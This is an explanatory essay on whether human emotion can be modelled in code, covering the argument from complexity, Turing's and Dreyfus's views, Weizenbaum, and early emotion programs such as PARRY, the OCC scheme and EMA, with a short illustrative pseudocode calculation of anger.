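# Can Human Emotion Be Modelled in Code? The Argument from Complexity

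## What the argument claims

The argument from complexity is an objection to human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can do. People's emotional reactions to events depend on who they are, whom they are with, what happened to them last year and whether they slept. According to the argument, a program that reacts as people do would have to model all such influences. Critics conclude that nobody could list, measure or program so many variables.

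In outline the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A complete model of human emotion needs an enormous set of variables, many of them poorly measurable.
2. Human-level AI needs a complete model of human emotion.

Therefore human-level AI is infeasible.

"Model" here means a behavioural model, a procedure that takes a description of a person and a situation and predicts what the person will feel or do. A complete model is right for every person in every situation. Both premises rely on this very high standard. The conclusion also assumes that nobody can build a model with that many variables, which neither premise states.

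Critics seldom set out the whole argument in one place. A popular version of the first premise appears in *Is artificial emotional intelligence possible?* (De Guire, 2012), a post on the American Ceramic Society's news blog. It quotes a talk by Rosalind Picard, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who named affective computing, the study of machines that deal with emotion. Picard said that people can make over 10,000 facial expressions, and that these change every second, across every face in the conversation, while the people involved play social games. She called reading them "probably the hardest computer science problem to solve in the next century" and the complexity "just astronomical". The post links to the talk without giving its title, but the talk was most probably Picard's *Technology and Emotions*, given at TEDxSF in San Francisco in June 2011.

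Picard was talking about recognising emotion. In the passage De Guire quoted, she did not mention human-level AI or call the problem insoluble, and in 2009 she had co-founded a company, Affectiva, to work on it. De Guire, not Picard, drew the gloomier conclusion that people would be on their own with one another's emotions for the foreseeable future. Other writers have made the count larger. PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?* adds roughly 400 vocal inflections and several thousand gestures to the 10,000 faces. With 3,000 gestures, that makes 12 billion combinations at any one moment.

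Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gives the clearest statement of the second premise. In a 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she said that nobody could build an AI on a level with people without first having "a complete theoretical understanding of all aspects of human psychology". The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a current version of the case in his book *Turing's Mistake*. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026), Denning holds that feelings, common sense, social interaction, practical skill and culture all rest on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A computer can only work on what someone has encoded, so on his account it cannot acquire this knowledge.

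At least one optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, agrees with the critics that emotion matters but disagrees about how hard it is to model. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that computers would already be superior if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, but that people keep their edge in emotional intelligence. He still expected a functioning artificial brain by 2029.

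### What an emotion consists of

Psychologists have many rival theories of emotion, but *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019), a review of the experimental literature, found substantial agreement that an emotional episode has five components. The first is appraisal, in which a person evaluates an event against their goals, standards and tastes. People appraise how unexpected the event is, whether it is good or bad for them, who caused it, how much control they have over it and whether it is fair. The other four are bodily change, such as a faster pulse or tense muscles; expression in the face, voice and gestures; an urge to act, such as to attack or withdraw; and the feeling itself.

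Scherer and Moors describe a sequence in which an event sets off an appraisal, and the appraisal produces the urge, the bodily change and the expression. In their account, the brain combines these into a feeling, which the person may then label with a word like "anger". The sequence also loops, because a pounding heart can change how someone appraises the event that caused it, and the new appraisal starts another round. A behavioural model that ran only once from event to reaction would leave out these loops.

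The example is a party where you overhear two friends saying unpleasant things about you. Scherer asked more than 3,000 working adults in several countries which emotions from a fixed list they would feel in this situation. Anger was the most common answer at 42.8%, followed by sadness at 38.3%, contempt at 23.8% and good humour at 14.2%, with smaller shares for worry, shame, guilt and fear. The shares add up to more than 100% because many people chose more than one emotion. People might react differently at a real party, but the answers vary widely for such an ordinary event.

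A model would need several kinds of information to predict what each guest will feel. It would need personal history, since a guest who was the butt of jokes at school may hear the remark differently from one who grew up among teasing brothers. It would need the relationship, because gossip from a close friend is worse than gossip from a colleague. It would also need bodily state, as *Elements of Neuroanthropology* includes hunger and illness among the general states that the brain processes in constructing an emotion. Finally, it would need the setting. In an example from *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025), the same surge of arousal becomes fear in a dark alley and anger when other people are watching.

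Culture supplies the concepts people use to sort such surges into emotions. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) reports that when people describe faces in their own words instead of choosing from a list, the emotions they see in the same muscle movements vary a good deal between cultures. Current goals may change even what counts as anger. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* offers the hypothesis that anger in a negotiation is organised around winning, and anger under threat around being effective or looking powerful.

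A camera can record a face and a sensor can record a pulse, but Scherer and Moors point out that there is no direct and objective way to measure an appraisal, an urge or a feeling. Researchers ask people about these or infer them from other measures, such as reaction times, and both methods introduce error. These difficulties support the words "poorly measurable" in the first premise.

Whether a machine feels anything is a different question from whether it can model behaviour. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) answer no to the first question, but grant that language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, mimic feeling with "uncanny skill".

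### Three targets

"Modelling emotion" can mean at least three different jobs, and the party shows how far apart they are.

Individual prediction means saying how one particular person will react, such as whether Anna, who has just overheard her friends, will be angry, sad, amused or some mixture. Aggregate prediction means saying how a group will react on average, or how its reactions will be distributed. Scherer's percentages are such a distribution. Anyone who has them can forecast fairly well how the next 3,000 similar adults will answer, but they are little help in predicting Anna's reaction. A program that replied "anger" for every guest would give the most common answer but be wrong about the 57.2% who did not choose anger. Similarly, life insurers know quite accurately how many customers of a given age will die this year but have very little idea which ones.

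The third job is competent response, which means replying or acting in a way that suits someone's emotional state. A response can do this even if nobody predicted the person's next reaction. If Anna leaves the room, a friend can follow her, ask what happened and offer to take her home. That is a decent thing to do whether Anna is furious or miserable, and the friend can find out which by asking.

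In the first premise, a complete model is one that predicts individuals without exception. Evidence that individual prediction is poor supports this premise but leaves open how well a program could do the other two tasks. The second premise makes human-level AI depend on the hardest of the three. Its critics object that people manage without a complete model of one another.

### Three kinds of barrier

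"Infeasible" is just as ambiguous, because the barrier may be one of principle or of practice. A barrier in principle is one that no amount of data, money, time or ingenuity could remove. For example, mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that no construction with ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. A practical barrier comes from limits on the available data, knowledge, computing power or labour, and it may last for centuries or disappear next year.

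Computational intractability lies between the two. A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it, but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a talk on the subtitling site Amara, illustrates this with sudoku and jigsaw puzzles. Checking a finished sudoku is quick, but finding the solution seems much harder because the number of possibilities is astronomical. With unlimited time, a machine could try them all. Intractability also concerns exact answers to every case of a problem, and fast methods can find good approximate answers to some intractable problems. Someone who calls emotion intractable therefore still has to show that an approximation would not be good enough.

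Boden considers the barrier practical. She told Oxford University Press that AI could equal human intelligence in principle, since there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain", but that it probably never will because the project is too difficult and too expensive. It is less clear whether Denning's barrier is practical or one of principle. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* says that tacit knowledge resists encoding "by its very nature", which would make the barrier one of principle. But the announcement supports this by saying that we do not know how to encode a skill and have no idea what to measure in the body that would reveal one. Both points are about present knowledge, and would be equally true if the barrier were practical but very high.

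### Counting situations and counting parameters

Popular writers who call emotion too complex to program usually cite a large number as evidence. Working through one such number shows how well it supports the claim.

Suppose that a person's reaction depends on twenty factors, such as closeness to the speaker, tiredness and past humiliations, and that each factor has five levels, from very low to very high. There are then 5^20, or about 95 trillion, different situations. A programmer who wrote one rule for each situation, at one rule a second without stopping, would need three million years. Each additional factor would multiply that time by five. If a model of emotion had to be a list of rules like this, the argument from complexity would succeed.

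But a list is the least compact form a model can take. Suppose instead that each factor adds its own effect. To predict how angry Anna will be, the model starts from a baseline, adds one amount if the speaker is a close friend and another if Anna is tired, and continues through all twenty factors. One of each factor's five levels serves as the reference point, so each factor needs four numbers. Twenty factors need 80, and the baseline makes 81. These 81 numbers, which statisticians call parameters, give a prediction for all 95 trillion situations, including those that nobody has ever been in.

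Real emotions are probably not so simple, because factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. *Studying the social dimension of emotion regulation* describes an economic game in which the effect of fair and unfair offers on players' emotions depended on whether the players were thinking about the other person's mind or distancing themselves from the situation. A model can include such interactions by adding parameters. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair needs 4 × 4 = 16 further parameters, which adds 3,040 to the original 81 for a total of 3,121. Adding every interaction among three factors brings the total to 76,081. Including every possible interaction brings it to exactly 5^20, which makes the model as large as the list.

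| What the model assumes about the twenty factors | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Each factor adds its own effect | 81 |
| Pairs of factors also interact | 3,121 |
| Groups of three also interact | 76,081 |
| Every situation is a law unto itself | 95,367,431,640,625 |

The number of situations is the same in all four rows, but the regularity of people's reactions differs. Counting situations cannot reveal that regularity, so someone has to observe how people react.

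The 10,000 facial expressions illustrate the same point. The figure goes back to the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who spent six years on a system for describing any facial expression and published it in 1978. Scientific American's *A Look Tells All*, a 2006 profile of Ekman, explains that the system has 43 elements, each a small movement such as raising the inner brow, and that the 10,000 are combinations of these. Many of the combinations signify nothing at all. Someone learning to describe faces has 43 movements to learn, then, and the number that made the problem sound hopeless came out of a project that two people finished. (Saying what a given combination reveals about the person's feelings is another matter, and much harder.)

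On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Affective Computing, Emotion, Privacy, and Health*, Picard said that social and emotional interaction is "much more complex than chess or Go". Go has around 10^170 legal positions, far more than the 95 trillion situations above, yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, without a table of positions. Picard may well be right that emotion is harder. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and always learn whether it did well, while Anna's evening provides no such score. But this difficulty comes from feedback and measurement, and has little to do with the number of cases.

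Even small models need data to estimate their parameters. A survey of 3,000 people provides about 37 people for each parameter of the additive model. For the model with pairs, it provides slightly fewer than one, which is too few to estimate all the parameters without further assumptions. The model with groups of three would need at least 25 times as many people. The more complex human reactions turn out to be, the more data a modeller needs, and this can be a large practical barrier.

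A defender of the first premise has a better reply than citing the big number, because the example assumes that the twenty factors are already known. In *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Denning says that whatever people take for granted in a conversation rests on earlier conversations, which rest on earlier ones again, in a pattern that is "endless and fractal". If so, no finite list of factors is complete, and a model built on twenty of them, or on twenty thousand, will sometimes be wrong about Anna for a reason that is not on the list. This rules out a complete model, which may never be wrong. For any lesser model, what matters is how often it is wrong and by how much. An endless chain of contexts does not settle that, since the distant links might matter a great deal or hardly at all.

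## Can behaviour be written as rules? Turing and Dreyfus, 1950 to 1976

Denning's endless chain of contexts has a forerunner in one of the founding papers of AI, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). The paper answers nine objections to the idea that machines could think. The eighth, which Turing called the argument from informality of behaviour, starts from the fact that nobody can write down what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Turing gave the example of drivers, who stop at a red light and go at a green one, but may meet a faulty light that shows both at once. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that may cause another difficulty later, which would need its own rule. Turing agreed that rules could never cover every case, even for traffic lights.

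Turing disagreed with what people concluded from this. In his reconstruction, they reasoned that someone with a definite set of rules for living would be no better than a machine, that there are no such rules, and that people therefore cannot be machines. This is a fallacy, because something without a complete set of rules for living may still be a machine of another kind, just as an animal that is not a poodle may still be a dog.

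Turing then looked for a valid version of the argument by separating rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that people can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him, and they hold whether or not he knows them. Turing took being a machine to imply being subject to such laws, so if no complete laws of behaviour governed people, people would not be machines. But the premise that there are no such laws is now unsupported. Anyone can find a gap in the rules of the road by thinking of an awkward case, but finding a gap in the laws of nature takes scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which a scientist could say, "We have searched enough."

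The same distinction applies when Anna overhears her friends at the party. No rule of etiquette covers what she should feel, and she could not state a rule for it herself. Critics who say that nobody can write down the rules of emotional life are right about rules of conduct. But the lack of written rules is not evidence about whether Anna's brain and history determine her reaction.

### The Manchester program

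To show how little a failed search proves, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, less than 1% of the machine's capacity. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

The program was a counterexample to the claim that observers can be sure of finding laws of behaviour wherever such laws exist. If the claim were true, observers should be able to work out the program in a reasonable time, for which Turing allowed a thousand years. At two seconds a reply, they could collect about 16 billion replies in that time, but there are 10^16 possible inputs, so more than 99.999% would remain untried.

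The barrier is still practical. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, as elsewhere in Turing's paper, then 1,000 units can hold at most 2^1000 different programs, a number with 302 digits. Twenty replies contain 320 digits in total, which could be enough to single out one of them. An observer who knew the machine and had unlimited time could try every possible program and keep those that gave the right replies, but no real computer could finish that search.

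A small mechanism can be impossible to infer from outside, so unpredictable behaviour is poor evidence of a large number of variables. Someone who cannot understand a friend's moods cannot tell from that alone whether they come from a million influences or from a short procedure whose output is well scrambled.

The example does not show that complete laws of human behaviour exist. It also raises a problem for anyone trying to model behaviour by watching people, since the laws might exist, be quite short and still never be found. How serious the problem is depends on how much people resemble the program. A programmer can make neighbouring numbers produce unrelated replies. People seem more regular. A guest who is slightly more tired than another will probably react in much the same way. A modeller can use such regularities without finding the mechanism behind them.

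### The right sort of answer

Turing had replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test matters for his reply to another objection, that a digital computer might be unable to mimic a brain because it moves between distinct states. A nerve cell responds to impulses of continuously varying size, and a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one.

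Turing granted the difference but argued that the interrogator could not take advantage of it. He compared the brain to a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which engineers used for some kinds of calculation. The analyser gives a slightly inexact answer when asked for pi, and a digital computer could not predict exactly what that answer would be. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

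Suppose that the analyser's own answers follow the same probabilities. To find how often the two machines agree, square each probability and add the results:

0.05² + 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.19² + 0.06² ≈ 0.37

The computer would therefore give a different answer from the analyser nearly two times out of three and still pass as an analyser. It predicts the analyser's answers in aggregate but not individually, which is enough for the imitation game.

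A machine could treat emotions in the same way. If asked how it would feel on overhearing friends say something unkind about it, it could answer "angry" about as often as people do, as long as the rest of its conversation fitted that answer. This would work only if the interrogator did not know the person the machine was imitating. If the machine were posing as Anna, her sister might detect it because she knows that Anna always laughs such things off. Turing's reply is convincing for a machine that only has to pass as human, but much weaker for one that has to pass as a particular person.

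### Sixty programmers or one child

Turing also estimated how much work it would take to write such a program by hand. He said he would be surprised if playing the game well took more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, about half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and calculated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With no days off, 60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits comes to about 1.1 billion digits. This is a large practical barrier, though a government could fund 3,000 years of labour. The estimate is weaker in assuming that the sixty people would know what to write.

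Turing wanted "some more expeditious method", and proposed a program that simulated a child's mind instead of an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would write the mechanism, and teachers would fill the sheets. Nobody could expect to get the child program right the first time, so an experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness.

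Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, signals that made the machine more or less likely to repeat its last action. Turing saw that these signals carry very little information. A boy who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before he could recite it. The machine would therefore also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

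Turing also considered how a machine governed entirely by rules could learn new ones. He answered that the rules describing how the machine learns stay fixed, while the rules it learns are less ambitious and may last only a while. The programmer has to write the fixed rules but need never know the learned ones. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. On this plan, nobody has to list the influences on Anna's feelings, because nobody writes the part of the program that deals with them.

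### Dreyfus on relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, accepted Turing's distinction but objected to how Turing used it. He asked why sceptics should have to prove that there are no laws of behaviour when nobody had shown that there are. He also found the phrase "laws of behaviour" ambiguous. He agreed that physical laws presumably cover behaviour in the sense of bodily movements. But no one in AI was trying to calculate a person's movements from physics, and he suspected that the calculation would be too large for any possible computer. Researchers wanted laws for meaningful actions, such as taking offence or making a promise, and the success of physics gave no reason to expect those.

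Many critics of the time argued that a machine would need to know too many facts. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had claimed that no program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. The reader has to know that toy boxes fit into playpens and not into writing pens, and Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was in a sense infinite. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), guessed that a machine would need only about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence, and invited doubters to multiply his figures by ten.

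Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, rejected arguments that rest on the sheer number of facts, including Bar-Hillel's appeal to infinity. He thought a machine could store a finite stock of facts and derive others as needed, so if human knowledge consists of facts, the only obstacle is storing and retrieving them.

Dreyfus argued that people's needs and purposes determine what counts as a relevant fact. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor about a man betting on horses. The man reads in the obituaries that the mother of a jockey named Smith died yesterday. He knows that Smith takes such things hard, so for once he bets against the horse's form. A computer might also have the death on file, along with the news that Smith's second cousin has become a dogcatcher in another city. According to Taylor, it would have to check the probable consequences of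 each fact before it could set any aside. The man notices the death because he wants to pick a winner and knows what grief can do to a rider.

Dreyfus argued that programming a machine to recognise the situation first and then look up which facts matter in it would lead to a regress. The machine would have to recognise the situation from features such as what people are wearing, how many are present or how warm it is. Which of those features matter depends on a wider situation, which the machine would have to recognise in the same way. For example, "the box is in the pen" might well refer to a writing pen if someone whispered it in a spy film. The regress would stop only at what Dreyfus, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, called the human form of life, the shared background that people take for granted by being people. He thought that nobody could write this down, since anyone who tried would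 again need some purpose for choosing what to include.

Dreyfus criticised programs in which an "emotion" was a signal that interrupted other work, an approach that programmers developed further in the following decades. He argued that people's concerns guide their thinking all the time by making some things stand out. He also argued that a programmer could not supply a list of needs, because people discover their needs by having them satisfied. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and he comes to see himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer could not simulate such indeterminate needs, because it exists only as a series of determinate states.

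The example of love is a real difficulty for the model with twenty factors, because its list would have to include a factor that did not exist when the list was made. But Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers does not follow. A machine can be in a definite state at every moment without anyone having decided in advance what it will pursue next year. Turing's child machine was meant to change in ways its makers had not foreseen.

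### The dinner invitation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to similar doubts. He had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations largely by rephrasing the user's statements. When a user wrote that she was depressed much of the time, ELIZA suitably replied that it was sorry to hear it, although it had no model of her. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines.

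In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum considered the question "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He thought a program might represent its literal meaning using the AI researcher Roger Schank's methods for breaking sentences into basic concepts. But the question may also express a shy young man's desperate longing for love, and Weizenbaum found it hard to see how such a program could understand that. To recognise the longing, a listener may need to know what loneliness is like and a great deal about the man's life, including how long he has taken to ask and how earlier refusals affected him.

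Weizenbaum himself said that this did not prove impossibility. The example also sets a standard of understanding that people often fail to meet. The woman in the example may take the question for a friendly suggestion about food and still answer kindly. If absolute understanding is beyond everyone, as Weizenbaum had written nine years earlier, then a machine's failure to reach it does not distinguish machines from people.

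His main objection was moral. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he allowed that AI might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion. Someone could accept this and still expect a program to predict emotions well.

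### Which arguments reach a machine that learns

Turing's estimate of sixty programmers and the objection that nobody can state all the rules of conduct apply only to programs that people write by hand. A learning machine instead needs examples and a way of generalising from them. Dreyfus largely restricted his own case in the same way. He wrote that he had been concerned only with attempts to program a fully formed adult intelligence, and that the question of whether a "child computer" could learn to become intelligent was beyond the psychology and computing of his day.

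Dreyfus doubted that learning would solve the problem, again because of the regress. Babies start with fixed responses to things like nipples and smiles, whereas adults respond to what things mean in a situation. If the machine only ever adds more fixed responses, it never gains an adult's flexibility. If it already responds to what things mean in a situation, the programmer has assumed what learning was supposed to produce. This dilemma leaves out gradual change, in which a response that is rigid at first comes to depend on more and more of its surroundings. Language models, which learned from text and had no list of relevant facts, now easily handle sentences like the one about the pen, so the regress of contexts has failed as a prediction about language.

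Dreyfus's argument from needs and the body would count against a learning machine as much as a hand-written one. He held that people organise their world by using their bodies to satisfy bodily needs, and saw "no reason to suppose" that anything without those capacities could gain access to it. The argument would not apply to a machine with a suitable body, and he did not rule out an artificial creature made of sufficiently human-like parts. But he was relying on the burden of proof, as he had objected to Turing doing. A machine without a body might learn a good deal about hunger or grief from what people say about them, and we could only find out how much by trying.

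Weizenbaum went further and argued that a computer's intelligence would be alien to human concerns no matter how the computer acquired it. This may be true of what a machine cares about, but it does not settle how well a machine could predict what people care about.

The Manchester program is also relevant to machine learning, although Turing did not present it that way. Like the observer who sees only numbers going in and coming out, a machine that learns from examples can succeed where similar cases have similar results, but even a skilled learner will fail if the mechanism is scrambled enough. The examples must also contain the relevant information. If the shy young man has never told anyone about his earlier refusals, neither a program nor the woman he invites can take them into account.

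## Programs that compute emotions, 1967 to 2010

While philosophers disputed whether anyone could write emotion down, a few psychologists and computer scientists were already trying. Their programs took a description of a situation and calculated an emotion from it. In Turing's terms, the researchers were looking for laws of behaviour, not rules of conduct, since the programs did not prescribe what anyone should feel.

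### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that human thinking is never wholly separate from feeling and serves many motives at once, while programs had no feelings and pursued a single goal. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, thought this was a fair description of existing programs and set out to improve them. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he assumed that the brain does roughly one thing at a time and asked how such a system could survive with many needs in an unpredictable world.

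Programs of the period organised their work as a hierarchy of steps that served one top-level goal. "Walk to the 1400 block" called on "walk the length of a block", which called on "step with left foot". Such a program can handle several goals by putting them in a queue, so that it deals with hunger after the walk is over. But a queue doesn't work when a goal has a deadline. A pedestrian who finishes walking the block before attending to a skidding lorry may be hit.

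Simon therefore added an interrupt. One process monitors for urgent needs while the main program runs. When it detects one, it interrupts the main program and starts another. The main program may or may not resume later. He listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs, and memories that arouse anxiety. For hunger and thirst, he suggested a number that rises with the hours since the last meal or drink and triggers the interrupt when it passes a threshold. He argued that much of what people call emotional behaviour is this mechanism at work.

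The theory is simple but explains a good deal. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation gets flustered because he keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, the two tasks merge and he no longer gets interrupted or flustered. Other people provoke strong emotions because they are the most active, least predictable and most important part of anyone's surroundings. As people grow up, they learn to notice more social signals that deserve an interruption, but also to anticipate them. Simon admitted that his theory could not predict which effect would be stronger. He relied instead on the common observation that social life gets more emotional through adolescence and calmer afterwards.

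He largely left aside the feelings themselves, and doubted that the theory covered experiences like being moved by music. A bigger gap for predicting reactions is that the theory describes when an emotion takes over but hardly distinguishes one emotion from another, since fear and rage are both interruptions. It also assumes that something has already recognised the noise as a danger. Still, any agent with several goals and little time needs a way to interrupt itself, and this is one source of the later claim that intelligence requires emotion.

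### PARRY, the simulated patient

In 1971, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford's computer science department, and two colleagues described PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. The interviewer typed a sentence in ordinary English, and the program responded with one.

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program compared each of the interviewer's sentences with stored word patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent sentences either threatened the patient with physical harm, as when the interviewer mentioned electric shocks or asked whether the Mafia knew where he was, or did him mental harm by humiliating or subjugating him. "You belong in a hospital" counted as subjugation, and a question about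 his sex life counted as an implied insult.

The program then adjusted three numbers, representing anger, fear and mistrust. Mental harm raised anger, physical threat raised fear, and mistrust depended on the other two. All three fell after a benevolent or neutral sentence. The program took its reply from one of several lists of ready-made sentences, chosen according to these numbers and the topics under discussion. If anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, for instance, an insult drew a hostile counter-attack, such as asking whether the doctor knew what he was doing. In a "strong" version, the numbers rose faster and the patient had delusions about the Mafia. PARRY carried nothing over from one interview to the next.

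In a test of the program, eight psychiatrists each interviewed it and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 wrong. The researchers then asked 100 members of a computing society, who might be better at spotting a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

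The result is weaker than it sounds because the test drew only 41 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of psychiatrists in general is about 36% to 66%, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The judges also read transcripts and could not ask questions. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

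Paranoia also helped to hide the program's failures. In one transcript the doctor asked how the patient liked the hospital, and PARRY answered that it did not communicate very much with others. A guarded patient might say that, but so might a program that had failed to interpret the question. Such failures would have been much harder to excuse in a simulation of a cheerful, talkative patient. Like Turing's computer passing as a differential analyser, PARRY only had to resemble a member of a class, not predict what a particular patient would say next.

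### Twenty-two emotions from three branches

PARRY used three variables to model one disorder. In 1988 Ortony, Clore and Collins published a general scheme for emotions in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. They wanted an account precise enough for a computer to reason about emotions, but did not claim that the computer would have any. Many programmers adopted the scheme under the name OCC.

In their theory, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to the consequences of an event, an agent's action or an object. People judge consequences against their goals, actions against their standards and objects against their tastes. An agent is usually a person, but it can be an organisation, an animal or oneself. These three kinds of emotion then divide according to whom the event affects, whether it has happened yet and who acted.

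| What the person reacts to | Emotion types |
| --- | --- |
| An event that affects oneself | joy, distress |
| An event that may happen | hope, fear |
| How the hoped-for or feared event turned out | satisfaction, disappointment, relief, fears confirmed |
| An event that affects someone else | happy-for, pity, resentment, gloating |
| One's own action, or someone else's | pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
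| An object | love, hate |
| An action together with its consequences | gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |

The last row contains compound emotions. Anger, for example, combines reproach for someone's action with distress at its result. On this account, someone who reads about a swindle in another country may feel reproach, and someone whose picnic is ruined by rain feels distress, but neither has all the components of anger.

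Other variables set the intensity of an emotion. The central variable is desirability for events, praiseworthiness for actions and appeal for objects. Global variables, such as how unexpected the thing was, how close it feels and how aroused the person already is, affect every emotion. Local variables affect only some emotions: likelihood matters for hope and fear, and pity depends partly on whether the sufferer deserved it. The program combines the relevant variables into a potential and subtracts a threshold to get the intensity. If the potential is below the threshold, the person feels nothing. The theory does not specify how much weight each variable should have.

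### A worked example

Suppose Anna has spent a month on an analysis, and her colleague Tom presents it to their manager as his own. The pseudocode below calculates her anger in the style of the OCC theory. All the numbers and the formula that combines them are invented. INPUT marks anything the program needs but does not compute.

```
INPUT desirability     = -0.8   # Anna wanted the manager to know it was hers
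INPUT responsible      = "Tom"  # the person Anna blames
INPUT praiseworthiness = -0.9   # how Anna judges what that person did
INPUT unexpectedness   =  0.5   # how far this departs from what she expected
INPUT threshold        =  0.3   # how much it takes to anger her today
INPUT weights          =  0.4, 0.4, 0.2

distress = desirability < 0
reproach = responsible is not "Anna" and praiseworthiness < 0

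if distress and reproach:
    potential = 0.4 * 0.8 + 0.4 * 0.9 + 0.2 * 0.5    # 0.78
    anger     = max(0, potential - threshold)        # 0.48
else:
    anger     = 0
```

The part of the program that computes anything is seven lines long, and a student could write it in an afternoon. Its output depends heavily on the inputs. If Tom does this every month and Anna saw it coming, unexpectedness drops to 0 and her anger to 0.38. If she slept badly and her threshold is 0.1, her anger rises to 0.68. If Tom did mention her name but the manager was not listening, Anna blames the manager instead. If she considers inattention a small fault, with a praiseworthiness of -0.2, her anger at the manager is 0.20.

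Other changes alter the emotion itself. If Anna blames herself for leaving her name off the slides, the theory predicts remorse. If she has since found an embarrassing mistake in the analysis, she may be delighted that Tom has claimed it, while still thinking he behaved badly. All of these versions use the same rules, and most involve the same events in the meeting room. The differences come from what Anna wanted, whom she blames and what she expected, and someone had to work those out before the program started.

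### EMA and the pigeon

A program that could work out these inputs for itself would be a considerable advance, and *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) describes one that partly does so. Marsella and Gratch developed the program, whose name is short for "Emotion and Adaptation", at the University of Southern California. It also drove the animated characters in training simulations, some of them for the US Army, in which people practised difficult conversations.

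EMA keeps a record, called a causal interpretation, of what has happened, what is now the case and what might follow. Each item has a probability, and a utility if the character cares about it. Links show which actions bring about or prevent which results. EMA computes the appraisals from this record. In Anna's case, the programmer would enter that she wants a promotion and that getting it depends on the manager knowing whose work it was. EMA could then calculate that Tom's talk was undesirable, and work out how likely the damage was and whether any action open to her would repair it.

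EMA uses a table of seven rows to turn appraisals into emotions. An unexpected change produces surprise. Something desirable produces hope while it is uncertain and joy once it is certain, and something undesirable produces fear while it is uncertain and sadness once it is certain. A character feels anger if someone else caused the undesirable thing and the character has some control over it, and guilt if the character has harmed someone else. EMA appraises every item in the record at once, so a character can have several emotions about one situation. It also adds these emotions up into a mood, which strengthens later emotions of the same kind.

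The strongest recent emotion triggers a coping strategy. If the character has some control, it may make a plan or ask for help. If it has little, it may run away, give up the goal, decide that the goal never mattered much, shift the blame or persuade itself that things will turn out well. Each strategy changes either the world or the record, and EMA then appraises the result and repeats the cycle. This is the kind of loop that Scherer and Moors describe in people, except that EMA has no bodily responses, such as a pulse, to reappraise.

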